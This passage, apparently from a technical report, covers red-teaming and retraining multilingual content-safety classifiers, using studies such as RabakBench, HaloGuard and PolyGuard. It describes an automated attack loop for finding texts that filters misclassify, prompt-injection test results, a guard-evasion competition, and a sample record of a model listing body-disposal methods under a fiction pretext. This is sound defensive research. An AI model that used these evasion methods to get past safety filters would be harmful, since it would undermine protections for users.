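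OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, with more than 100 outside testers who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). Ten people first tried an early version, then 30 tried one with early safety measures, and 65 tried a later one with better measures. In the last phase, 65 testers used the nearly finished model through the iPhone app. OpenAI also ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of what the user and the model said.

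About 100 people can't have covered most of the 45 languages in depth, and they also had to test many other things, including copyright, impersonation and scientific knowledge. OpenAI warned that its moderation might cause too many refusals in conversations that weren't in English, so testers working in other languages should record harmless replies that the system blocks as well as unsafe ones that it lets through.

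### Programs that search and people who check

Programs can try far more attacks than people can. Appen reports that in one test, OpenAI's automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. The test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and each scenario had a predefined criterion for success. Defining in advance what counts as hateful in Chilean slang is much harder, so people need to check what a program finds.

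Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, combined programs and people to build RabakBench, the Singapore benchmark behind several of Mustafa and Wu's figures in the previous section. They searched in Singlish for errors in five filters, including LionGuard, a classifier made for Singapore, and OpenAI's moderation service. The search ran in a loop:

1. An attack model wrote a Singlish text that it considered safe or unsafe.
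2. The filter classified the text.
3. A critic model reviewed the result and the earlier attempts, then suggested how to make the next text more authentic, more varied or harder to classify.
4. The program saved any text that the filter got wrong, whether it was a miss or a false alarm.

A human reviewer then discarded texts that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.

An attack model can mislabel its own text. If it writes a harmless joke and labels it unsafe, the program will record a miss even though the filter was right. Chua and colleagues therefore relabelled the texts, again using language models for most of the work.

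To choose the models, they had six trained people who were fluent in Singlish label 50 examples. They then compared each of six candidate models with each person in turn. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if the model's labels for example $i$ match those of the other five people at least as well as person $j$'s labels do, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ examples and $m$ people, the model's score is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}$$

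A score of 0.8 would mean that, 80% of the time, the model did at least as well as the person it was compared with. Chua and colleagues chose Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and labelled all 1,341 Singlish texts by the models' majority vote. The three models' agreement with the human consensus was between 0.68 and 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but 50 examples are too few to measure it well for the rarer of the six harm categories.

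Even with people involved, Chua and colleagues treated one local expression inconsistently. They write that Singaporeans use a phrase about jumping onto the train tracks to express frustration, and they criticise filters for classifying it as self-harm. Yet their instructions to the labelling models gave a sentence containing that phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. A model following those instructions might also label the phrase as self-harm.

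About 77% of the benchmark's texts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would get an F1 of 87 out of 100, higher than the best average among the 13 filters tested, which was 82. The automated search collected texts that its target filters got wrong. Four of the 13 filters were targets, so the benchmark is probably harder for them than for the other nine.

Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and kept the labels from the Singlish originals. Native speakers rated the Tamil translations at 2.5 out of 5, compared with about 4 for the other two languages. Poor translations may explain part of the low Tamil scores, but they can't explain WildGuard's near-total failure, because Qwen3Guard scored 83 on the same texts.

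### Ten testers in Spanish and Basque

Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues (2025) relied only on people in *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models*. In February 2025, ten staff and students from universities in Seville and Mondragon spent six hours looking for biased or unsafe replies from OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and Salamandra, a small open model from a Spanish government programme. Each tester had a prioritised list of topics, drawn from 8 types of bias and 14 safety categories, and filled in a form after every conversation.

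The team held 670 conversations and judged that 254 of them (38%) contained biased, unsafe or otherwise inappropriate replies.

| Model and language | Conversations | Failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini, Spanish | 349 | 103 | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek R1, Spanish | 60 | 19 | 31.7% |
| Salamandra, Spanish | 181 | 78 | 43.1% |
| Salamandra, Basque | 80 | 54 | 67.5% |
| Salamandra, both languages | 261 | 132 | 50.6% |

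Ordinary users would see far fewer failures, because these testers were trying to cause them. The sample is too small to rank o3-mini and R1. DeepSeek's website was often overloaded, and with only 60 conversations, R1's true rate could easily be 12 points higher or lower. The Basque figure comes from three testers and one model.

The testers ran Salamandra on their own machines, used R1 through DeepSeek's website, and used o3-mini through a ChatGPT account or OpenAI's developer interface. The comparison therefore mixes a bare model with services that may have had filters. It can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the models, or which outputs a moderation classifier missed.

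A second team member reviewed the conversations that testers had marked as failures and disagreed about only two, for a kappa of 0.956. This suggests the team applied its standards consistently. But reviewing only the marked conversations can't reveal failures that the first tester overlooked. Ten colleagues in Spain may also all miss an insult that is used in Peru.

The exercise is most useful to a team retraining a classifier as a guide to where to look next. The bias and safety failures average about 11 per category, spread over three models and two languages, so the team would need to find or write many more examples first.

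### Deciding what a finding is

OpenAI asks its testers to record the prompt and the reply, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm and a level of risk. Testers also note how they chose that level and any context a reader would need. In a campaign about one language, this context might include a word's regional meaning, since the reviewer may come from another country.

OpenAI then has to work out what each finding means for its policies. Ahmad and colleagues describe three questions:

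- Does an existing policy cover this? OpenAI's policies include its usage rules, the categories of its moderation service and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.
- If so, does the output violate the policy?
- If no policy covers it, should the company write a new one or change how the model is meant to behave?

If an output violates a policy and the classifier missed it, the output is a candidate for retraining. If it looks bad but is allowed, it may still be useful as a harmless example. If no policy covers it, annotators have no rule to apply until someone writes one.

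Testers of GPT-4o found that the model occasionally began imitating the user's voice, which the existing policies did not clearly cover. OpenAI decided that the model should use only a set of approved voices, and built a classifier to detect any other. On OpenAI's internal test, the classifier's recall was 100% both in English and in all other languages pooled. Its precision was 96% in English and 95% in the other languages.

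Findings can also become tests. When outside testers tried DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, they found gaps involving misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm. OpenAI used some of their prompts as seeds, and had GPT-4 write many similar ones. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether this language model refused each prompt that broke the policy or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable. Because the tests were automated, OpenAI could repeat them without asking the testers back. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many prompts the seeds produced or how often the system failed. (Similar methods can multiply training examples, as the next section explains.)

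A test in Persian shows why a team shouldn't add every finding to the classifier's training set. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It asked each model eight questions about antisemitism and the Iran war, ten times in English and ten times in Persian. (This would make 640 responses, but ADL reports 800.) All four models were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English.

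One question used a Persian adjective, roughly "Jewlike", that attributes bad qualities to Jews. Gemini consistently called the term antisemitic when answering in English but rarely did so in Persian, where it mostly discussed national interests and strategy.

A reply that endorsed the slur would probably violate a hate policy, but one that analyses foreign policy without commenting on the slur probably wouldn't. The remedy for the second kind is to change the assistant. ADL also criticised Persian answers that didn't seem to account for the start of the war, a gap in knowledge that a moderation classifier shouldn't flag. Most of ADL's findings seem to be about the assistants, and few would be useful for retraining a classifier.

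The size of the gap is also unclear, because ADL did a qualitative analysis and did not report failure rates. Its researchers read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked a random sample of only 20. Some of the softer wording could have come from the translation.

### Labelling across languages

Annotators need a policy that means the same thing in each language, and a literal translation may change its meaning. For instance, Spanish speakers usually translate "harassment" as *acoso*, but that word also covers school bullying and stalking, so two annotators might apply the category to different things. A safer policy describes the conduct and gives local examples of text that does and doesn't count.

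Chua and colleagues wrote a policy specific to Singapore that defines hate as an attack on one of eight traits, which they took from the country's constitution and employment guidelines. Sexuality isn't one of the eight, so their annotators had to label homophobic abuse as an insult, though many other policies would call it hate. An operator that combined data from both kinds of policy without relabelling it would teach its classifier contradictory rules.

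Ford and colleagues found that translated guidelines can work well. They gave two groups of raters the same five-point harm scale, translated for the Mexican group. Raters agreed 74% of the time in Spanish and 71% in English.

The person who finds a failure may not be the best person to label it, because testers who are trying to break a system may be inclined to see its mistakes as serious. In *Towards Red Teaming in Multimodal and Multilingual Translation* (2024), testers looked for serious errors in a translation model in nine languages, including Spanish, and produced 438 usable records. Linguists reviewed the records and changed 64 labels, moving 25 of them from critical to non-critical categories.

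Annotators should know the regional variety as well as the language. *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* gives the example of *trola*, which means a lie in Spain but is a sexual slur against women in Argentina and Uruguay. The masculine form, *trolo*, is a homophobic slur there. An annotator from Madrid who knows only the meaning used in Spain could label an Argentine insult harmless.

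People in two countries can give the same Spanish text opposite labels. In *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) asked three people in Spain and three in Mexico whether each of 1,229 word pairs, such as a nationality and a trait, expressed a stereotype.

| Annotators who saw a stereotype | Spain | Mexico |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of three | 65.8% | 89.6% |
| At least two of three | 31.0% | 35.2% |
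| All three | 11.6% | 9.6% |

The majority-vote results for the two countries were similar, at 31% and 35%, but the verdicts on individual items were sometimes opposite. All three Mexican annotators saw a stereotype in the pairing of "Guatemalan" with "indigenous", and none of the Spanish annotators did. Two of the three Spanish annotators saw one in a pairing of Filipinos with slavery, and no Mexican annotator did. Some of these reversals may be chance, since each country had only three votes per item, but they are still a good reason to store labels by country.

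People within one country disagree too. In *MexHat*, Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026) report that annotators split on about 34% of their Mexican videos, most often over whether a video was offensive or harmless. One of the most common words in the offensive videos was *wey*, everyday Mexican slang for "dude". A classifier trained on such data might learn to treat *wey* as a warning sign, much as OpenAI's 2022 classifier did with hashtags.

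Hate policies are especially hard to apply because they concern social groups. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language across world regions, found that annotators disagreed most on items that mentioned such groups. They disagreed less on randomly chosen items, even though these came from texts already known to divide annotators.

Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy when harmful items are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

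$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two annotators agree on 91% of items. If each labels half the items harmful, chance would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.82. If each labels 10% harmful, chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.50.

Different agreement measures can also give very different results for the same labels. In Ford and colleagues' data, where most ratings were low, one chance-corrected measure (Gwet's AC2) was above 0.9 in both languages, while another (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 overall. A team comparing its Spanish and English labels should use the same measure for both and make sure harmful items are about equally common in the two samples.

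Low agreement can come from careless annotators, but also from mixing annotators from different countries, as the Twitter audit in the previous section suggested. The team may then need separate labels for each country. If annotators from the same country disagree, the policy may be unclear, and the team can rewrite it and have the items relabelled. Audits like those OpenAI ran in 2022 can help find individual annotators who have misunderstood a rule.

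### One finding, from discovery to label

The record below begins with a conversation that Romero-Arjona and colleagues published. The entries from "Classifier" down are invented to show how an operator might continue it.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Found by | A tester in Spain, working by hand, February 2025 |
| System | DeepSeek R1, through its public website |
| Language | Spanish |
| Request | The user claims to be a novelist and asks for realistic ways for a character to dispose of a body |
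| Reply | A list of ten methods [text withheld] |
| Classifier | Scored the request 0.12 and the reply 0.34, with a threshold of 0.50, so flagged neither |
| Risk level | Medium, because the advice could be used outside the story |
| Policy | Covered by the rule on advice for illicit acts |
| Violation | Reply: yes. Request: no |
| Annotators' votes | Reply: two for illicit advice, one for harmless. Request: three for harmless |
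| Final labels | Reply: illicit advice. Request: harmless |
| Regional check | No regional vocabulary, so annotators from one country are enough |

The request and the reply need separate labels. Novelists ask about crimes in good faith, and a reply could be useful to them without helping anyone commit one. If the team labelled the request harmful because of the reply it led to, the classifier would learn to flag questions from crime writers.

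The record also includes the vote on the reply, because the final label alone wouldn't show that one annotator disagreed. If annotators split in the same way on other replies to fiction writers, the policy probably needs a clearer rule about how much detail a story can justify.

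## Building a multilingual training set from a few findings

Adding one example to a million others barely changes a classifier. To change how it scores a kind of text, a team needs hundreds or thousands of examples in varied wording, along with harmless text that looks similar. Red-teamers rarely find that many failures. The ten testers in Seville and Mondragon, for instance, found about 11 per category.

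Teams therefore multiply what they have. Suppose, for illustration, that testers find a classifier missing Spanish messages that pressure an elderly relative for money. The new training material might look like this:

| Material | Example | Label | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written variant | The same pressure, from a grandson instead of a niece | Harmful | Variants are too tidy and too alike |
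| Harmless partner | A daughter asks how to tell whether someone is pressuring her father | Harmless | The partner may drift into advice for the abuser |
| Translation | Both of the above in Portuguese | Same as the original | The meaning or tone may change |
| Native writing | A social worker in Mexico writes messages like those she has seen | Needs a new label | Slow and expensive |

Twenty findings with 25 variants each, and a partner for every variant, make 1,000 examples. Translating these into eight more languages brings the total to 9,000. All of them come from the same 20 findings, though, and one wrongly labelled finding would leave 225 harmless texts mislabelled.

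### Variants written by a model

HaloGuard 1.0, released by the company Astroware in July 2026, is an unusually well-documented example of this process. It comes in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters and checks only users' prompts. Astroware started with a written policy rather than a batch of findings, but a team could use most of the same steps to generate more training examples from its findings.

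The policy has 46 parts, 29 on harms and 17 on ordinary topics, which divide into 2,940 narrow subcategories. Astroware used these to produce a dataset of 1,259,451 prompts, according to *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the smaller model's documentation page. Narrow subcategories make the prompts more varied, because a model asked for "harmful prompts about violence" tends to repeat the same few. Within a subcategory, Astroware also varied how the user asks, how much detail they want and what format they want it in. With three options for each, as in its arson example, that makes 27 combinations.

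Model-written prompts tend to be grammatical and explicit, while real users write fragments and make spelling mistakes. A classifier trained on model-written prompts may learn the writing model's style. Astroware therefore gave the writing model a real prompt to imitate in length, tone and vocabulary. The model usually wrote longer prompts than requested, so Astroware skewed the requested lengths shorter.

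A model can also write something that doesn't match the label it was asked for, which is how unchecked synthetic data made OpenAI's classifier worse in 2022. Astroware had another model compare each prompt with the policy and rewrite those that had drifted. (Rapid Response, a method covered in the next section, also relies on model-written variants.)

### Harmless partners

For each harmful subcategory, Astroware listed the words it shares with legitimate text and the legitimate uses most easily confused with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate uses include a forensic scientist's work on detecting accelerants. The writing model then produced a harmful prompt and a harmless partner, called a paired counterfactual, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The shared words serve the same purpose as those in OpenAI's 2022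 templates.

The source pool contains 155,769 of these partners. Each takes one of nine angles, such as legal, historical, journalistic or clinical, and mentions four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or similar. A search-based check corrected the roughly 3% of these references that were wrong.

These angles are mostly professional or scholarly. A worried parent might ask about the same subject in much plainer words, and a classifier trained only on scholarly partners might flag the parent's question. Ordinary harmless prompts, which make up 17% of the dataset, may reduce this problem. Another 48% are harmless prompts close to a harmful subject, and 35% are harmful.

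English partners seem to be enough for a classifier to learn to tell harmful from harmless in Spanish, but not in languages with little text. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations for English prompts, then tested it on machine translations. They measured how often it scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance.

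| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Harmless look-alikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Scores look fine in nearly every language when the harmless prompts are on different topics from the harmful ones. When the harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones, the Amharic score falls close to chance. Amharic also had the worst translations, which may explain some of its drop. But the Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, and only Telugu fell sharply. A second model showed the same pattern. Balani and Panda didn't train on look-alike partners in the weaker languages, so whether that would close the gap is unknown, but it is the obvious thing to try.

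### The classifier that flagged the weather

At first, Astroware translated only the harmful half of its data. The resulting classifier scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

In that training set, Chinese characters appeared almost only in harmful prompts. The classifier could therefore label Chinese training examples correctly from the script alone. English-only tests would not have exposed this, and a test of recall in Chinese would have made the classifier look excellent.

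Astroware addressed this by translating each harmful prompt together with its harmless partner, so that every language appears among both the harmful and the harmless prompts. It translated the pairs into 46 languages besides English, including Spanish, and produced an average of about 17,000 records per language.

Spanish uses the same alphabet as English, but a classifier can still learn to treat the language itself as a sign of harm. If a team adds 2,000 harmful Spanish messages that the classifier missed to a mostly English dataset, and no harmless Spanish, common words like *que* and *para* become evidence of harm. Teams can easily make this mistake because red-teamers report misses, while nobody reports the ordinary messages that the classifier handled correctly.

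### Translating harmful text

Language models often refuse to translate harmful text. *Translate, then Detect* calls this a key risk and reports that a model further trained for translation refused less often. Whether a text gets translated can also depend on the target language. In *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of older models, a harmless sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered a content filter when the target language was Czech.

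One workaround is to send unsafe text to a conventional translation service such as Google's, which rarely refuses, and everything else to a language model. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes this for training an assistant. It would be risky for training a classifier, which might learn to tell the two translators apart instead of learning to tell harmful text from harmless text.

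Astroware chose a language model for each group of languages and normally used it for both halves of a pair. Grok 4.20 translated the Spanish, for example. The instructions specified the script and level of formality. Models tend to turn slang into standard prose, so the translator also had to name the tone of the original before translating, and then keep it.

Three automatic filters checked the results.

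The refusal filter exists because a model asked for a Swahili translation wrote a refusal in Swahili instead. A filter that searched for English refusal phrases let it through, and it entered the data with a harmless label. Astroware switched to comparing meanings. A model called BGE-M3 turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists in any language. The filter drops an output if it is too close to any of 16 standard refusals $r_k$:

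$$\max_{k} \cos\big(e(x), e(r_k)\big) > 0.72$$

Actual refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the threshold sits in a wide gap.

The repetition filter catches translations in which a model keeps repeating words or phrases, as one model did in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. It drops a translation if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct, or if any pair of adjacent words repeats four or more times. It ignores translations of fewer than eight words, where a little repetition is normal.

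The intent filter uses another language model to check whether a harmful prompt is still equally harmful and specific after translation, and drops the prompt only if the answer is clearly no. Astroware doesn't run this check on harmless prompts because a harmless prompt softened in translation is still harmless. However, a translator could also drop a "not" and turn a question about avoiding harm into one about causing it.

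### Amharic, where the check failed

In a pilot on 30 harmful-side Amharic translations, the intent filter rejected 29. The refusal filter and a manual review both indicated that the rejected translations were accurate. The intent filter's model apparently couldn't read Amharic well enough to judge them. Astroware switched the intent filter off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Given that result, switching off the filter was reasonable. It would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic text and left the harmless counterparts, so the classifier might have learned that Amharic is always safe. But the remaining filters detect only refusals and loops, so a mistranslation like the Bengali prompt about heating a car would pass both and keep the label "harmful".

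The languages where translation is least reliable get the least checking. The translator, the checker and the classifier's base model can all share the same weakness, so adding another model may not help much. People who read Amharic could help by checking a random sample of the translations. If they found 20 wrong out of 200, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 15%, which is precise enough to decide whether to use the batch.

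Another check doesn't require a model that can judge harm in the target language. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Nvidia's multilingual guard, translated each text back into English and kept it only if an English classifier gave the original and the back-translation the same label. (This is a different Joshi from the one who ranked languages by their data.) The check would probably catch the heated car. It still requires a translator that can read Amharic, and it discards good translations when the back-translation is garbled. It also wouldn't detect slang that had become formal prose if the label stayed the same.

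### Keeping the languages in proportion

Adding 46 languages at one point raised the share of harmless translations in the dataset to 65.6%, and the classifier began missing more harmful prompts in English. Astroware hasn't published how many more it missed. The likely reason is that a classifier trained mostly on harmless text becomes more likely to label prompts harmless.

Astroware responded by limiting the translated data. Each language could contribute at most eight records per subcategory, or about 23,500 in all, and eight per type of formatting change. Astroware exempted English from the subcategory limit and kept all the original English records. After these changes, the dataset was 37.3% English, 44.7% harmless translations and 18.0% harmful translations.

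Astroware's figures show about 2.5 harmless records for every harmful one in the translated data and about 1.2 in English. This doesn't match its description of the balance within each language as about one to one, apart from losses to refusals. Refusals remove 5% to 20% of the harmful records in a typical language, far too few to explain the difference. Ordinary harmless prompts and extra look-alikes probably account for most of it. A prompt's language therefore still helps predict its label, though much less than when only harmful text was translated.

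The pairs and translations also complicate testing. If a harmful English prompt is in the training set and its Spanish translation is in the test set, the classifier may score well only because it has memorized the topic. Ordinary duplicate detection won't catch this because the two texts share few words. Astroware treats a prompt, its partner, their reformatted versions and all their translations as one family, and puts the whole family in either the training set or the test set. A team working from red-team findings should do the same with all examples derived from a finding.

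### Results by language group

The table below combines HaloGuard's error rates with the harmful share of its data in each group. Spanish is in the second group. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, the documentation page for the larger model, gives the same error rates.

| Language group | Harmful share of data | False positives, 0.8B | Misses, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Misses, 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
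| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages, Turkish and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| African | 36.1% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

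The guard raises fewer false alarms in the second group than in English, and has only slightly more misses. There is no separate figure for Spanish. In the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, it flags more than half of harmless prompts, which would make it unusable there at this threshold.

The table contradicts Astroware's claim that these two groups have the smallest amount of harmful data, since three groups with better results have smaller harmful shares. Too little harmful data would also be an unlikely reason for a classifier to flag too much. Astroware mentions two other possible causes: holding back more of these groups' data from training and losing more of their harmful prompts to refusals. Poor translations of the harmless partners could also be responsible, since nobody checked the meaning of the translations.

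The results probably cover fewer languages than the group names suggest. The published averages match these rows if the second group counts as ten languages, East Asia as three and each of the other groups, including English, as one, which is exactly the mix in PolyGuardPrompts. If the figures come from that test, "Indic" means Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means Thai, and the other seven Indic and five Southeast Asian languages would have no published results. The African languages for which Astroware turned off the intent check have none either.

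Another paragraph on the 4B page describes the opposite problem. It reports few false alarms in any group, but the smaller model missed 52.3% of harmful prompts in Indic languages and 66.7% in Southeast Asian ones. Both sets of figures could be real if they came from different thresholds. In that case, the guard can't separate harmful from harmless prompts well in these languages at any threshold.

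### Weekly red-teaming, in English

Astroware also runs a continuous red-teaming competition to supply new training examples. In each weekly round, anyone can spend four days submitting prompts meant to get past the guard and make the AI agent behind it misbehave. A language model judges whether harmful content got through. When the aim is to extract secrets planted in the agent's environment, a program checks for the exact text instead, because a language model might accept made-up secrets that look real. Astroware then spends three days selecting the successful attacks and retraining the guard, and the next round begins against the new version.

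The competition removes near-duplicates and pays more for new kinds of attack, so participants have a reason to keep looking for different weaknesses. But the underlying text of every submission must be in English, even if it is disguised. Astroware can translate the successful submissions, as it does with its other hand-written repairs, but the competition won't find failures that occur only in Spanish.

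No published record yet shows how the guard improves from week to week. For an earlier model, Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* reports that average F1 rose from 85.8 to 86.5 after training on the company's synthetic data and on attacks that red-teamers found. It is unclear how much of that small gain came from the attacks.

### PolyGuard's translated and natural conversations

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that lets researchers compare translated and natural text. It has 1.47 million items based on WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and its translations into 16 languages. Another 430,000 items come from real conversations between people and chatbots in many languages. The translations kept the labels of their English originals, while GPT-4o labelled the natural conversations.

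Kumar and colleagues trained the same models on each part and on both together:

| Base model | Training data | F1 on PolyGuardPrompts | F1 on other multilingual tests | Recall on eight sets of unsafe text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Translated | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Natural | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |
| Ministral, 8B | Translated | 84.3 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
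| Ministral, 8B | Natural | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Ministral, 8B | Both | 83.4 | 73.9 | 77.3 |

Training on translations greatly improves results on PolyGuardPrompts, which was translated from the same English collection as the training data. On tests from other sources, training on natural conversations works as well or better with less than a third as many examples. The recall column is weaker evidence because recall is measured only on unsafe text. A much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did worse on those tests when trained on natural data alone.

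The natural data also differs in subject. Sexual content and sex crimes dominate it, while non-violent crime and hate dominate the translations. So some of the difference may come from what the texts are about rather than how people wrote them.

PolyGuard's translations into Spanish were decent for short texts and worse for long ones. GPT-4o rated a sample of 1,725 items translated by the model used for Spanish, and marked 80% of the prompts as entirely correct and 3% as bad. It marked only 34% of the assistant responses as entirely correct, although most of the others had only a few errors. A team that wants to catch unsafe outputs should therefore check translated responses separately.

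People checked 50 Spanish items and rated the translations 84 out of 100 on average. Their majority labels for the English and Spanish versions always matched. But the same raters saw both versions, which makes consistent labels more likely, and they often disagreed with one another about whether a text was harmful. The sample also mixed training items with test items, and a better system had translated the test items.

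Removing bad translations may matter less than one would expect. When Kumar and colleagues used an automatic filter to drop them, the Ministral version improved but the Qwen version got worse on most tests. They suggest that messy translations may prepare a guard for messy text. Joshi and colleagues found that quality filtering raised their guard's average F1 from 83.1 to 84.2. Both filters relied on automatic judgments, and neither result is much evidence of what would happen in a language where most translations are bad.

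### Translation or native writing

Few methods cover as many languages as translation, because one set of English labels can serve dozens of languages without a new annotator for each. Training on some languages also seems to improve results in others. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of training languages from two to four, F1 on prompts in 17 languages rose from 79.1 to 84.3. Going from four to nine added only 0.7 points. The four were English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so the guard model apparently learned a good deal about Spanish without any Spanish safety data. Translation is less useful for languages where its quality is poor. Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages because the models available for them weren't good enough.

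Translating English training data can't add harms that the data lacks. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated tests likewise inherit the harms of their English source. It instead defines 25 types of harm for each country from local institutions, platforms and laws. A team could write training examples from such a list.

Translation can also lose slang and tone. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) kept people in the translation process to preserve harmful local expressions, and still found implied or context-dependent toxicity hard to detect. Harmless local speech matters as much, because current methods can suppress legitimate dialect and messages that mix languages, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). HaloGuard's translated records each use only one language,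 so they teach it little about a family that switches between Spanish and English.

As a compromise, Joshi and colleagues had a language model pick out English examples tied to a particular culture and rewrite them for the target culture before translation. In the Indian version, for example, a request for jokes about Jews became one for jokes about Sikhs. Several models relabelled each result, which stayed in the dataset only if its label hadn't changed.

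Average F1 rose from 81.7 with plain translation to 82.8 with adaptation. It is doubtful that cultural fit was the reason, because the largest gains, of 4.0 and 3.0 points, were on PolyGuardPrompts and XSafety, which both consist of translated English prompts. The gain was 1.1 points on the Aya red-teaming set, which people wrote directly in each language. Perhaps the rewriting helped mainly by making the data more varied. The rewriting model sometimes returned the text unchanged or swapped only a few names, and since it worked in English with a fixed policy, it couldn't add local slang or new kinds of harm.

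For languages with very little text, locally written examples may not be enough either. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations with culturally localized prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The models represented the two versions almost identically, but in most model-language pairs, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal they produced in English. This finding is about assistants' refusals, but it suggests that a guard built on such a model may need many more examples in the language, whoever writes them.

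Translation into Spanish is fairly reliable, so a team can translate examples of plain threats or requests for dangerous instructions. The money saved can pay native speakers to write examples where translation fails. If writers earn $30 an hour and produce 15 usable texts an hour, 1,000 texts cost $2,000 before labelling.

The word *trola* is a slur in Argentina but just means a lie in Spain. No English sentence would translate into a good training example of it. Writers in Buenos Aires could supply insults that use the word, and writers in Madrid could supply harmless complaints about somebody's lies. These examples would make natural paired counterfactuals.

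## Updating the classifier, and alternatives to retraining

Once a team has a few thousand new examples, it has to decide how much of the classifier to change. Changing more lets the classifier learn more, but it costs more and can make the classifier worse at what it already did well. For instance, further training on Spanish examples alone may make it worse in English. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

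*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes two common defences against forgetting. Developers can update only some of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or they can penalise changes to the weights that matter most. Both have worked in practice, but neither is guaranteed to prevent forgetting. Researchers often study forgetting on the assumption that the old training data is gone. A company that has kept its data can take the simpler option of mixing old examples in with the new ones.

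### Four ways to add the examples

| Method | What the team trains | Cost and speed | Risk to earlier skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full retraining | Every weight, on old and new data merged | Highest, because each pass covers all the data | Low if the mix stays balanced |
| Fine-tuning | Every weight, starting from the current classifier, mostly on new data | Fewer examples, but the same memory | Highest |
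| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Less memory, often hours on one graphics processor (GPU) | Lower, but not zero |
| New output layer | A small network on top of fixed text embeddings | About a minute on an ordinary processor | Low, because retraining on everything is cheap |

If the team adds the 9,000 examples from the previous section to an existing training set of 1,000,000, each pass of full retraining covers 1,009,000 examples. That is about 56 times as many as the 18,000 in a pass of fine-tuning on the new examples and an equal number of old ones. Full retraining may still be worth the money for a small guard model, since it lets the team set the balance of the whole dataset.

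The usual kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. With a rank $r$ of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so the team trains only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. If an update goes badly, the team can remove the adapter to restore the old classifier exactly.

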